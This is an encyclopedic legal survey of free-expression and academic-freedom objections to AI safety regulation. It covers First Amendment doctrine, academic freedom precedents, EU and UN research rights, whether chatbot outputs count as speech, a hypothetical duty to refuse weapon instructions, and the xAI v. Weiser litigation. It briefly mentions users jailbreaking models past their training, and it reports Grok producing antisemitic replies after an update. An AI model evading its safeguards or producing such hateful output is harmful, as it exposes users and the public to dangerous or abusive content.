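# Free Expression and Academic Freedom Objections to AI Safety Regulation

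## The rules, the rights and the legal tests

Free expression and academic freedom objections to AI safety regulation are arguments that governments, in trying to make artificial intelligence safer, restrict speech, research or teaching that the law protects. The disputed rules may limit what a chatbot can tell its users, control who can publish a model, require official approval before release, make developers disclose safety information, or keep certain research and data out of general circulation. In the United States, most objections rest on the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech. European and international law protect scientific research more directly. Supporters reply that the rules govern dangerous conduct, leave most research alone, or prevent enough harm to justify the burden.

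A biologist at a public university might train a model on protein sequences to propose new enzymes, publish a paper on the method, and post the model's weights for other laboratories to download. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they let anyone run or alter the model. Students in her undergraduate course might use a commercial chatbot to work through problem sets.

Safety rules could affect each of these steps. A licensing law could require permission before she trains the model, at least if the training used more computing power than a legal threshold, and a restriction on hazardous biological data could deny her some of the sequences. A secrecy rule could prevent her from publishing the paper. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a scheme in which federal agencies would classify sensitive AI findings much as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research.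 It also considers requiring government approval for training, for the release of weights, and for access through an API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers), so she might need separate approval to post the weights. In the classroom, a state law might limit what the chatbot may say or require a warning on its answers. The company that runs the chatbot may also have chosen, without any legal requirement, to make it refuse questions about pathogens. A disclosure law would probably apply to that company, and an exemption for universities might spare the biologist some of the other rules.

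A student sees the same AI refusal whether the company chose it or a statute requires it, but only a refusal required by statute gives anyone a First Amendment case.

### How an American court proceeds

The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, sets out the questions a court usually works through, though courts vary their number and order. The threshold question is whether the government is behind the restriction. The First Amendment binds legislatures, agencies, prosecutors and public universities, but not a company that filters its own product, a journal that rejects a paper, or a private university that disciplines a professor. The biologist therefore has no constitutional claim against the chatbot company, though she might have one against an official who forced the company to install the filter. In *National Rifle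 Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the NRA to proceed with a suit alleging that a New York official had pressured businesses she regulated to stop doing business with the group as punishment for its advocacy.

Most university science depends on public money, which complicates the legal analysis. The government may choose which research to fund and set terms within the programme it funds, but it may not use the grant to control what the recipient says outside that programme.

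The court then asks whether the rule regulates speech. Legally, speech includes writing, pictures, video, creating and sharing information, and some conduct that communicates, such as burning a flag in protest. A law that restricts only non-expressive conduct may escape First Amendment scrutiny altogether, in which case the government needs little more than a rational reason for it. The biologist's paper is clearly speech, but it is less clear whether her weights are. Lower courts have protected computer code where it communicates ideas, and lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot's output is speech and, if so, whose.

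Some laws aimed at conduct also restrict speech. A federal statute forbids material support to foreign terrorist organisations, and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) a group of Americans wanted to teach such organisations how to pursue their aims by peaceful legal means. The Supreme Court accepted that the statute was aimed at conduct, but examined it as a restriction on speech because the conduct that triggered it in this case was communicating a message. It upheld the statute on national-security grounds. The ruling is useful to defenders of AI safety rules because it allowed the government to restrict even the teaching of peaceful methods.

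A few categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and obscenity, receive little or no protection. For all other speech, courts next ask whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service. The rule was content-based because the limits depended on what a sign said. Courts are most hostile to rules that favour one opinion over another, and sometimes strike them down without applying the full test.

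Whether a law is content-based can depend on how it defines what it covers, and judges disagree about such definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes a Utah law and a Florida law with similar definitions of a social media platform. A trial court found Utah's law content-based because it separated sites where users "interact socially" from sites for news, sports or commerce. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, found Florida's law content-neutral because, in its view, the definition referred to a form of expression and not to subject matter. Drafters of AI laws face the same problem. A rule for every model above a certain amount of training computation doesn't mention subject matter, but a challenger who had already persuaded the court that a model was speech would argue that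 a rule for models trained on viral genomes is content-based.

### The tests

How a court classifies a rule usually determines which test it applies, and the test often decides the case. Content-based rules ordinarily face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and is the least restrictive means of serving it. Courts have accepted national security and the well-being of children as compelling interests, but the government still rarely wins, most often because the rule covers too much or too little. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not identified an actual problem that the ban would solve.

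Content-neutral rules ordinarily face intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest need only be important, and the rule may burden somewhat more speech than necessary, but not substantially more. Under this test, New York City could limit the volume of concerts at a bandshell in a public park because the limit did not depend on what the musicians played and left them other ways to reach an audience.

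In hard cases, judges may disagree about which test applies. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. The majority treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, according to a memo from the Wisconsin Legislature (2025). Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the law directly regulated speech based on its content and that strict scrutiny should apply.

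Under either test the government needs evidence. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the harm must be real and not merely conjectural, and that a preventive restriction must address a serious problem and materially help solve it. This requirement is a particular difficulty for AI safety rules, because many of them aim to prevent disasters that have not happened. Preventive laws can still survive. In *Humanitarian Law Project* the Court deferred to the government's prediction about how terrorist groups would exploit the help they received, and did not require proof that this particular teaching had led to violence.

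A prior restraint stops speech before publication, either by an outright order or by requiring the speaker to get permission first. English governments of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries licensed printers in this way, and the First Amendment was in large part a reaction to that practice. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court demanded procedural safeguards, including a duty on the censor to go promptly to court and justify the ban. Judges apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints but do not treat every licence as censorship, since states license many businesses and professions for health and safety reasons unrelated to suppressing speech. Much of the argument over approval of AI models is about whether it resembles a prior restraint or this ordinary kind of licensing.

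Compelled speech is speech that the government forces a person or company to express or carry. New Hampshire punished drivers who covered the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their licence plates, and in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) the Supreme Court held that the state could not make people display it. Rules that compel a particular message usually face strict scrutiny, although courts apply a lighter test to some rules that require companies to disclose facts about their own products.

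The form of the lawsuit also affects its chance of success. The biologist could challenge a law as it applies to her own model, and a win would normally help only her. A trade association is more likely to challenge the whole law on its face. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court made facial challenges harder to win. The challenger must set out the full range of situations the law covers and show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. That is hard to do for an AI statute that covers coding tools, chatbots and protein models alike.

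Vagueness is a separate ground for challenging a law. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for people to gather on a pavement and behave in a manner "annoying" to passers-by, because people differ in what annoys them. When a vague law affects speech, people protect themselves by saying less than it allows. The same concern underlies the leading American case on academic freedom.

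### Academic freedom in American law

Academic freedom is the freedom to research, teach and publish without outside control, and both professors and universities claim it. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University distinguishes an individual freedom, which protects a professor's choices about teaching, research and publication, from an institutional freedom, which protects a university's choice of staff, subjects, methods and students from government interference. The two often support the same position, but they would conflict if the biologist's own university told her to withhold the weights. She would assert her freedom as a researcher, and the university could answer that such decisions are a matter for its own academic judgement.

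The constitutional version of the idea dates from the Cold War. New Hampshire's attorney general, investigating subversive activities for the legislature, questioned the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy about a lecture he had given at the state university. Sweezy refused to answer, and a court held him in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1957. The National Constitution Center's *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* reproduces the main opinions. In his, Justice Felix Frankfurter argued that political power must keep out of a university's intellectual life "except for reasons that are exigent and obviously compelling". He also listed four freedoms of a university: to decide who may teach, what may be taught, how, and to whom.

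These passages have stayed influential longer than their legal authority would suggest. Only four justices supported Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion, which rested on the narrower ground that nothing showed the legislature had wanted the answers Sweezy refused to give. Frankfurter wrote for himself and one other justice. Justice Tom Clark complained in his dissent, which FindLaw publishes, that there was no opinion for the Court because those who voted to reverse did so "on entirely different grounds".

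Ten years later, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed academic freedom in *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967). New York barred "subversive" people from teaching in its public universities, and several staff at Buffalo refused to certify that they were not Communists or to answer a question about advocating the overthrow of the government. Justice William Brennan called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment" and said that the amendment forbids laws that cast "a pall of orthodoxy over the classroom". The holdings rested on more conventional grounds. The Court found the ban on "treasonable or seditious" words too vague, since a teacher could not tell whether carrying the *Communist Manifesto* down a public street would break it. It found the ban on Communist Party members too broad, because it also covered people who did not intend to further the party's unlawful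 aims.

Academic freedom's status as a constitutional right is unsettled. The Free Speech Center notes that the Supreme Court has never specifically listed it as a constitutional right and that judges have no consistent framework for such claims. *Academic Freedom as a Constitutional Right* (Gilbertson, 2026) points to a further gap. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, but it expressly left open whether this rule applies to scholarship and teaching. Lower courts have since disagreed on that question. It is a serious one for professors at public universities, because research and teaching are their official duties.

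Mark and Scher, who write from an AI safety perspective, find "broad precedent" that the First Amendment protects academic freedom and conclude that it will protect academic AI research. They are probably right about published papers, which are speech no matter who writes them. Their conclusion is less secure if it means that professors have more protection than other speakers. *Sweezy* and *Keyishian* both concerned political loyalty, and neither involved a rule against a dangerous laboratory method or data set.

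The institutional claim is now before the courts. Harvard sued when the federal government froze and terminated research funding and tied future money to changes in curriculum and governance. It won in the trial court in 2025, and Gilbertson reports that the government was appealing as of April 2026. Harvard is a private university, so the First Amendment protects it from the government but does not restrict how it treats its own professors. Staff at private universities who are in a dispute with their employer have to rely on contracts, faculty handbooks and professional norms, above all the 1940 statement of principles of the American Association of University Professors.

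### Europe and the right to science

European Union law explicitly protects academic freedom. Article 13 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom shall be respected. A European researcher can therefore invoke the right without first persuading a court that a model or a data set is speech. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it applies to both the AI Act and national enforcement of it.

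The law allows more limits on research than the words "free of constraint" suggest. The official explanation, on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13* page, derives the right mainly from freedom of thought and expression. It requires researchers to respect human dignity and permits the limits that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows. Those limits must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as national security, public safety or the protection of health. A biosecurity rule would easily meet the purpose requirement, so the dispute would be over whether it went further than necessary.

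Little case law shows how strictly judges would police that. *Academic freedom in Europe* traces how the expulsion of the Central European University from Hungary brought Article 13 before the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court ruled against Hungary, whose law had set conditions for foreign universities that this one could not meet. The case concerned a government's control over an institution, not hazardous research.

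Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". Under Article 4, a state may limit these rights only by law, only in ways compatible with their nature, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the treaty added that states bear a strict burden of justification when they limit the content of research. Article 15 can support either side of a safety dispute, because the public has an interest both in the benefits of science and in protection from its hazards. American courts will not enforce the covenant, because the United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

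### The participants

Civil-liberties groups supply much of the legal argument against the rules, but they differ on how much regulation they would accept. Barthold (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that most current proposals are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny, and that states have only narrow room to act. Coleman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, testified to Kentucky legislators for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). He objected to identity checks, compulsory labels and limits on what general-purpose chatbots may say, but he also urged the state to use its fraud, defamation, consumer-protection and civil-rights laws against AI harms and to amend them narrowly where they fall short. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose lawyers fought the export licensing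 of encryption software in the 1990s, also campaigns for privacy laws that would bind technology companies.

AI companies are divided too. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law requiring safety disclosures from developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), while xAI sued the state over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Both companies restrict their own chatbots, which the First Amendment allows because they are private firms.

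Mark and Scher, who work at organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk, favour government approval of models. But they concede that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional.

Legal scholars rarely agree fully with either side. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that AI has no rights of its own, but that restrictions affecting human speakers or audiences raise serious constitutional issues. An essay in Lawfare argues for strict scrutiny of rules on language models, but would treat models built for tasks such as protein folding like any other scientific data. The biologist's model would fall in that second group. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and therefore wants the doctrine rebuilt.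 Scientists also disagree. In 2024, California considered a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it, partly because she expected it to damage academic research.

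## Rules on what AI systems may say

A legislature can directly prohibit some of what AI systems produce. In 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification", which means generating a realistic "intimate part" that the original picture did not show, and set a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued five days before the law took effect and called it an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to the company and to such apps but agrees that the ban is not narrowly tailored. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and did not discuss whether its free speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day.

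Lawmakers can also require developers to take precautions rather than regulate individual answers. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib describes a system in which a developer trains a model, evaluators test its answers for danger, and the law attaches consequences to the results. The developer might be barred from releasing a model that regularly gave highly dangerous answers, and might have to pay for each failure if failures were occasional and milder. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, thinks effective rules must depend on outputs because nobody can yet read the internal rules a model learns in training well enough to certify them as safe.

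Courts can influence outputs through lawsuits brought after someone has been hurt, because the prospect of damages affects what developers let their models say. A law can also govern the values a developer trains into a model, for example by requiring the developer to change training data or instructions so that answers favor or disfavor a view. In a second lawsuit, *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI accused Colorado of doing this.

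All of these methods raise the question of whether a chatbot's answers are speech. A judge who decides that they are not has little reason to apply strict scrutiny to any of these methods.

### Why outputs might be protected

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) concedes that an AI program has no constitutional rights and, as far as anyone can tell, no self to express. It bases its case for protecting AI output on the rights of the people who use and make the program.

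Volokh and colleagues consider the user's right to receive information the strongest ground for protecting AI output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court found that the law burdened the addressee's rights, even though the sender was a foreign government. Volokh and colleagues add that courts periodically hold that dead people have no constitutional rights, yet readers plainly have a protected interest in reading Aristotle and Machiavelli. They conclude that a state could not stop chatbots from criticising the government or discussing abortion or climate change, since readers might find those arguments useful when they vote or make moral decisions.

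Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer a possible objection that listeners have a right only to the information left after the government regulates its source. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller of possessing an obscene book under an ordinance that did not require him to know its contents. The Supreme Court reasoned that a seller liable for every book on his shelves would stock fewer books, and the public would lose lawful ones along with the obscene. A developer liable for every bad answer has a similar incentive to make its model refuse lawful questions. *Smith* is good authority against such strict liability but weaker authority against a duty to take reasonable precautions, because the Court objected to liability without knowledge and did not hold that booksellers were immune.

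The user may also be a speaker. People use chatbots to draft letters, fill gaps in their articles, and gather research that they later publish. Volokh and colleagues compare this with filming the police in public. Several federal appeals courts protect such filming because the recording supplies material for later speech, even though the person filming is not saying anything. The comparison works well for a student drafting an opinion piece, but it is weaker for someone who wants instructions to follow and has no plan to share them.

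The developer's claim depends on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 social media case. Besides ruling on facial challenges, Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. Barthold extends this reasoning to AI firms, which he regards as making editorial choices when they choose training data, set training objectives, and build guardrails.

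Volokh and colleagues draw a similar comparison with a publisher hiring reporters, but less confidently. A company influences its own speech whenever it dismisses an employee or saves money it could spend on publicity, and the First Amendment surely does not protect every such decision. Chatbots also give many answers that nobody at the company foresaw. Volokh and colleagues think the question is hard and perhaps unnecessary to settle, given the users' rights. *Moody* does not settle it either, because the platforms were choosing among posts that people had already written, and the majority expressly set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of their own.

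### Why they might not be

Salib argues that no one with First Amendment rights communicates through a chatbot's answers. He contrasts them with the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border guard for a totalitarian state. Its designer built the game to make a point about the banality of evil. The 2011 decision on violent video games protects such games because they communicate their makers' ideas. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot wants a system that can say almost anything, so most of its answers concern subjects the maker knows nothing about, and many advance opinions the maker would reject. Even a developer who wanted every answer to reflect its own thoughts could not ensure this, because no one writes the model's weights or can predict its reply to a new prompt.

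Salib rejects the user's claim for a related reason. People ask chatbots questions to get something they had not thought of, and asking a question does not make someone the author of the answer. He also thinks corporate ownership adds no speech protection, since a corporation's speech rights come from those of the people behind it.

Scholars had a similar argument about search engines. Stuart Benjamin argued in 2013 that a ranking based on links communicates its programmers' view that links are a sign of quality. Tim Wu replied that programmers mostly want a search engine to do something and aren't trying to say anything with it. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, writing about automated accounts in 2019, thought that greater distance between a programmer and a bot's words should not reduce protection. Salib says that view may have been right for older software, whose makers specified a narrow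 range of messages in advance.

His description fits a chatbot's answer about an obscure chemical reaction better than its manner on political subjects, which developers work hard to control. Volokh and colleagues point to Constitutional AI, a method in which researchers give a model written principles for answering. Grok supplies evidence for both sides. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that Musk repeatedly had the model adjusted for users who wanted more right-wing answers, which looks like editing. In July 2025, shortly after an update that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, it produced many antisemitic replies praising Hitler, and the company took it offline. If the company did not intend those replies, it is hard to call them its editorial message. A developer's claim to editorial expression is therefore stronger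 for behaviour it deliberately trained than for answers nobody planned.

Salib would give AI outputs some protection, treating them either as the words of a speaker who has no rights but whom Americans have an interest in hearing, or as tools for making speech. Rules on listening and on tools face intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient test, so legislators would have wide but not unlimited discretion. Both sides therefore accept that listeners' interests matter but disagree about how much.

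Unlike *Lamont*, which favours the listener, *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) favours the government. American academics had invited the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel to speak, and officials refused to admit him. The Supreme Court acknowledged the academics' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal under a very deferential test. Barthold calls the case "a wash". The decision rested largely on the federal government's unusual power over immigration, and a state regulating chatbots has no comparable power. When a rule targets ideas, *Lamont* is the closer precedent, and Salib's lower tests look too lenient.

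### Justice Barrett's question and the *Garcia* order

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* and wrote a concurrence that discussed algorithms. If people at a platform decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that choice even when the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less certain about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice in that case.

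She did not answer, and no other justice joined her opinion, but her two examples still help distinguish between developers' claims. A company that trains a model to stay neutral on abortion resembles the platform with a rule about candidates. A company that trains a model to be "helpful", and then defends whatever the model happens to say, is closer to the platform that delegates the judgement. Her question does not affect the listener's claim, because readers can value a text whatever its origin. Barthold thinks that requiring a human choice behind each output is both legally wrong and unworkable. Volokh and colleagues, writing before *Moody*, had warned that sorting outputs by the amount of human involvement would lead to unclear distinctions.

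In May 2025, a trial court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company that ran a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones* after her teenage son, who had formed an attachment to it, killed himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output of the chatbot's large language model (LLM) was speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

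The order exposes a gap in the argument from listeners' rights. A right to receive speech seems to require that there be speech to receive, and Volokh and colleagues respond that speech is valuable for what it does for its audience. Judge Conway asked for more than that. But she did not adopt Salib's position, because she left the question undecided rather than holding that outputs fall outside the First Amendment. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and the order does not bind other judges. Barthold thinks she was plainly mistaken. A fairer criticism is that she put the burden of explanation on the defendants even though readers obviously treat the words as meaningful language.

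### A duty to refuse weapon instructions

A statute might require developers to take reasonable measures to make general-purpose chatbots refuse to give practical instructions for building a weapon capable of mass casualties. Such a statute would restrict answers by subject, so it would be content-based if outputs are protected speech. Salib notes that instructions for making a toxin differ from instructions for making bubble bath only in their content.

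*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) is the best-known precedent on dangerous speech. The Supreme Court reversed Ohio's conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had advocated violence at a rally. It held that a state may punish such advocacy only when it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The duty to refuse would fail this test, because a developer does not intend its model to help a murderer, and building a weapon might take months, so the harm is not imminent. Salib treats this as a serious threat to safety laws.

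There is good reason to doubt that *Brandenburg* would apply. It protects people who try to persuade others, partly because listeners have time to reject the message before anything happens. Someone who asks for weapon instructions needs no persuading, and a delay that would let others argue against a speech may only give a weapon-maker time to finish the work.

The law on speech that helps people commit crimes is a closer fit, although the Supreme Court has never set a general rule for it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of the motion before the court, that it intended criminals to use the book. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. A 1999 federal statute makes it a crime to teach people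 to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the particular recipient plans to use it for one.

Both rules depend on the speaker's state of mind. A developer whose system answers millions of strangers usually lacks the necessary intent or knowledge, and the same difficulty arises with other categories of speech that receive less protection. Sunstein suggested that regulators could fairly easily restrict AI outputs in those categories, but Salib replies that even there the government must usually prove some fault, such as recklessness in the case of threats. A duty to take reasonable measures partly addresses this problem, because it penalises carelessness in building the system rather than blaming the developer for each answer. It would still discourage some lawful answers, so a court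 would want a clear definition of what the model must refuse.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* supports the government more strongly. The Court allowed a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful methods, such as how to use international law, and weapon instructions are far more dangerous. When it rejected a claim that parts of the statute were vague, the Court also distinguished specific skills and specialised knowledge from general knowledge. An AI law could draw a similar line between practical assistance and textbook biology.

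The ban in *Holder* applied only to help given to, or coordinated with, organisations that the speaker knew were terrorist or had been designated as terrorist. Anyone could still speak independently on the same subjects, and the Court was careful not to suggest that Congress could restrict independent speech. A chatbot rule would cover every user, nearly all of whom have no connection with terrorism. *Holder* therefore supports deferring to the government's judgement about danger, but it does not show that a restriction on the whole public is narrow enough.

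The duty would then have to survive strict scrutiny. The government could easily meet the first part of the test, since preventing mass murder is a compelling interest. The challenger would argue that less restrictive measures are available, such as prosecuting people who build weapons and controlling the materials they need, and that much of the information is already in libraries. The government could answer that punishment does little to deter a person willing to die in an attack, and that no later remedy repairs the harm. It would also need evidence that the model gives a malicious user meaningful help beyond what a library provides, since otherwise the rule would burden speech and prevent little harm.

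A narrow version would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, and Salib himself thinks a law confined to the most dangerous outputs might. But he worries that such a law would not work, because users find prompts that get around a model's training (jailbreaking). He wants a "buffer zone" in which the law also applies when a model explains how to make much less dangerous substances, such as tear gas or rat poison, since those answers suggest that someone could extract worse. He thinks a rule with this margin of error might fail, citing *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), in which the Supreme Court kept an internet indecency law on hold because parental filters seemed less restrictive.

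Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding only a small category of outputs and requiring developers to show that their safeguards withstand determined jailbreak attempts. Whether a model discusses rat poison is at best indirect evidence of how well those safeguards hold, and chemistry students and farmers have ordinary reasons to ask about it. Salib's claim that outputs are unprotected therefore matters most for broad safety rules, since a narrow rule may not need it.

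### Control of a model's opinions

Suppose the statute barred chatbots from expressing a disfavoured opinion, such as that the state's governor is corrupt or that its climate policy is a mistake. If outputs are speech, this is viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat more harshly than any other kind of restriction. The government could not rely on *Holder*, because it would be trying to protect people from an idea, not an attack. Narrower drafting could not save the law either, because its aim is illegitimate.

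A rule on what AI systems may say might fail even if courts found that outputs deserve less protection. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance that, as the state court had read it, covered only "fighting words", a category that government may normally punish. The Court still struck it down because it singled out fighting words about race, religion and similar subjects. Salib cites the case to show how hard it would be to regulate racist outputs if they were protected speech, but it may also count against his own position. If a government may not favour some messages over others when it could ban them all, it probably may not do so among chatbot answers in which the public has a recognised interest.

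Barthold draws his political argument from Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which books vanish from a Soviet library and rewritten histories replace them. He argues that a government with power over a language model could do the same more quickly and with less chance of anyone noticing. He cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of American adults, and 74% of those under 30, used AI to find information. He urges conservatives and liberals alike to imagine their opponents controlling the answers AI gives.

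Both parties have backed measures that draw free expression objections. Colorado Democrats sponsored the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The Constitution gives the government more latitude in its own purchases than in rules for everyone, but the order still gave companies that wanted federal contracts a reason to adjust their models. A year later, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported a federal proposal against state AI laws that named Colorado's, although the state had already repealed it.

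Some people will answer that private owners already shape these opinions, and that Musk is no more accountable to Grok's users than a censor would be. This concern about concentrated power is legitimate, but the *Moody* majority rejected the idea that a state may correct private speech to achieve a balance it prefers. Laws on fraud or market competition could address some of the problem without prescribing which views a model should express.

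Anti-discrimination rules are harder to classify. A model that ranks job applicants may give lower scores to one racial group, and a law requiring the developer to fix this changes the model's outputs. The state will say that it is regulating hiring, while the developer may say that the state is regulating opinions about merit. A federal court faced this problem in Colorado's dispute with xAI.

### *xAI v. Weiser*

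Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined high-risk systems as those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses that deployed these systems also had duties. After a postponement, the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

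xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, and that the statute would force it to alter Grok's training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything). Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes its claim that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The company relied heavily on an exemption in the definition of discrimination, which left out differential treatment meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It said this showed that Colorado was favouring one side of a political argument. xAI also alleged that the law was too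 vague, denied equal protection and interfered with interstate commerce.

Colorado could have made a strong reply to the broadest version of the free speech claim by citing *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). The Supreme Court observed in that case that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but that this does not make the ban a regulation of speech. A score used to decide who gets an interview looks much like part of the hiring process. xAI's best precedent was another Colorado case, *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that the state could not use its anti-discrimination law to force a designer to create wedding websites expressing a message she rejected. That precedent would help xAI more if the state tried to change Grok's answers to questions about racial justice than if it tried to correct a hiring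 tool.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Clearinghouse's case file, *xAI v. Weiser*, shows that it did so under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the United States intervene in equal-protection cases of general public importance, so its complaint concerned race, not speech. The department argued that companies facing liability for unequal results would adjust their systems by demographic group until the results were equal, and that a law against discrimination would therefore cause race-conscious treatment.

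On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung put the case on hold and temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had jointly asked him to do so because the legislature was expected to replace or amend the statute. He reasoned that a pause would save the parties money, harm no one and serve the public interest. He did not consider whether Grok's outputs are speech or whether xAI was likely to win, so the order is no precedent for either side of the free speech debate.

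Within weeks, the legislature replaced Senate Bill 24-205, which never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that supports such laws, lists the provisions removed, including the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement that deployers assess their systems' impact. The new law mainly requires notices, documentation, and a chance for people to correct their data or ask for human review. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

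The replacement also leaves out most ordinary chatbot use. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. xAI could probably keep the general version of Grok outside the law by adopting such a policy. EPIC suggested that the changes might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The changes weaken the claim about Grok's trained values most. A challenge to the documentation duties would be a narrower dispute about compelled disclosure.

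The lawsuit remains open. Judge Chung's order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, so Colorado may not pursue violations of the new law that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The rules were still an interim draft on 26 October, when Crenshaw (2026) requested changes on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The docket on Clearinghouse, last updated on 16 November, shows only a lawyer's withdrawal since April. If the attorney general adopts the rules by his statutory deadline of 1 January 2027, xAI will have until late January at the latest to file its motion and, if it continues the case, to rewrite its complaint to address the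 new law.

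## Limits on sharing model code and weights

A government can restrict who may have a copy of a model without regulating the model's answers. Whether that restricts speech depends partly on whether the developer wants to share a paper about the model, the code that trains or runs it, or the weights.

In a 1990s case about encryption software, the MIT computer scientist Harold Abelson gave the example of an ancient method of finding square roots, traditionally credited to Heron of Alexandria. To find the square root of 10, one guesses 3, divides 10 by 3, and averages the result with the guess, which gives about 3.17. Repeating the step with 3.17 gives a closer answer. A paper describing the method teaches it to a reader, but someone still has to do the arithmetic or program a computer to do it.

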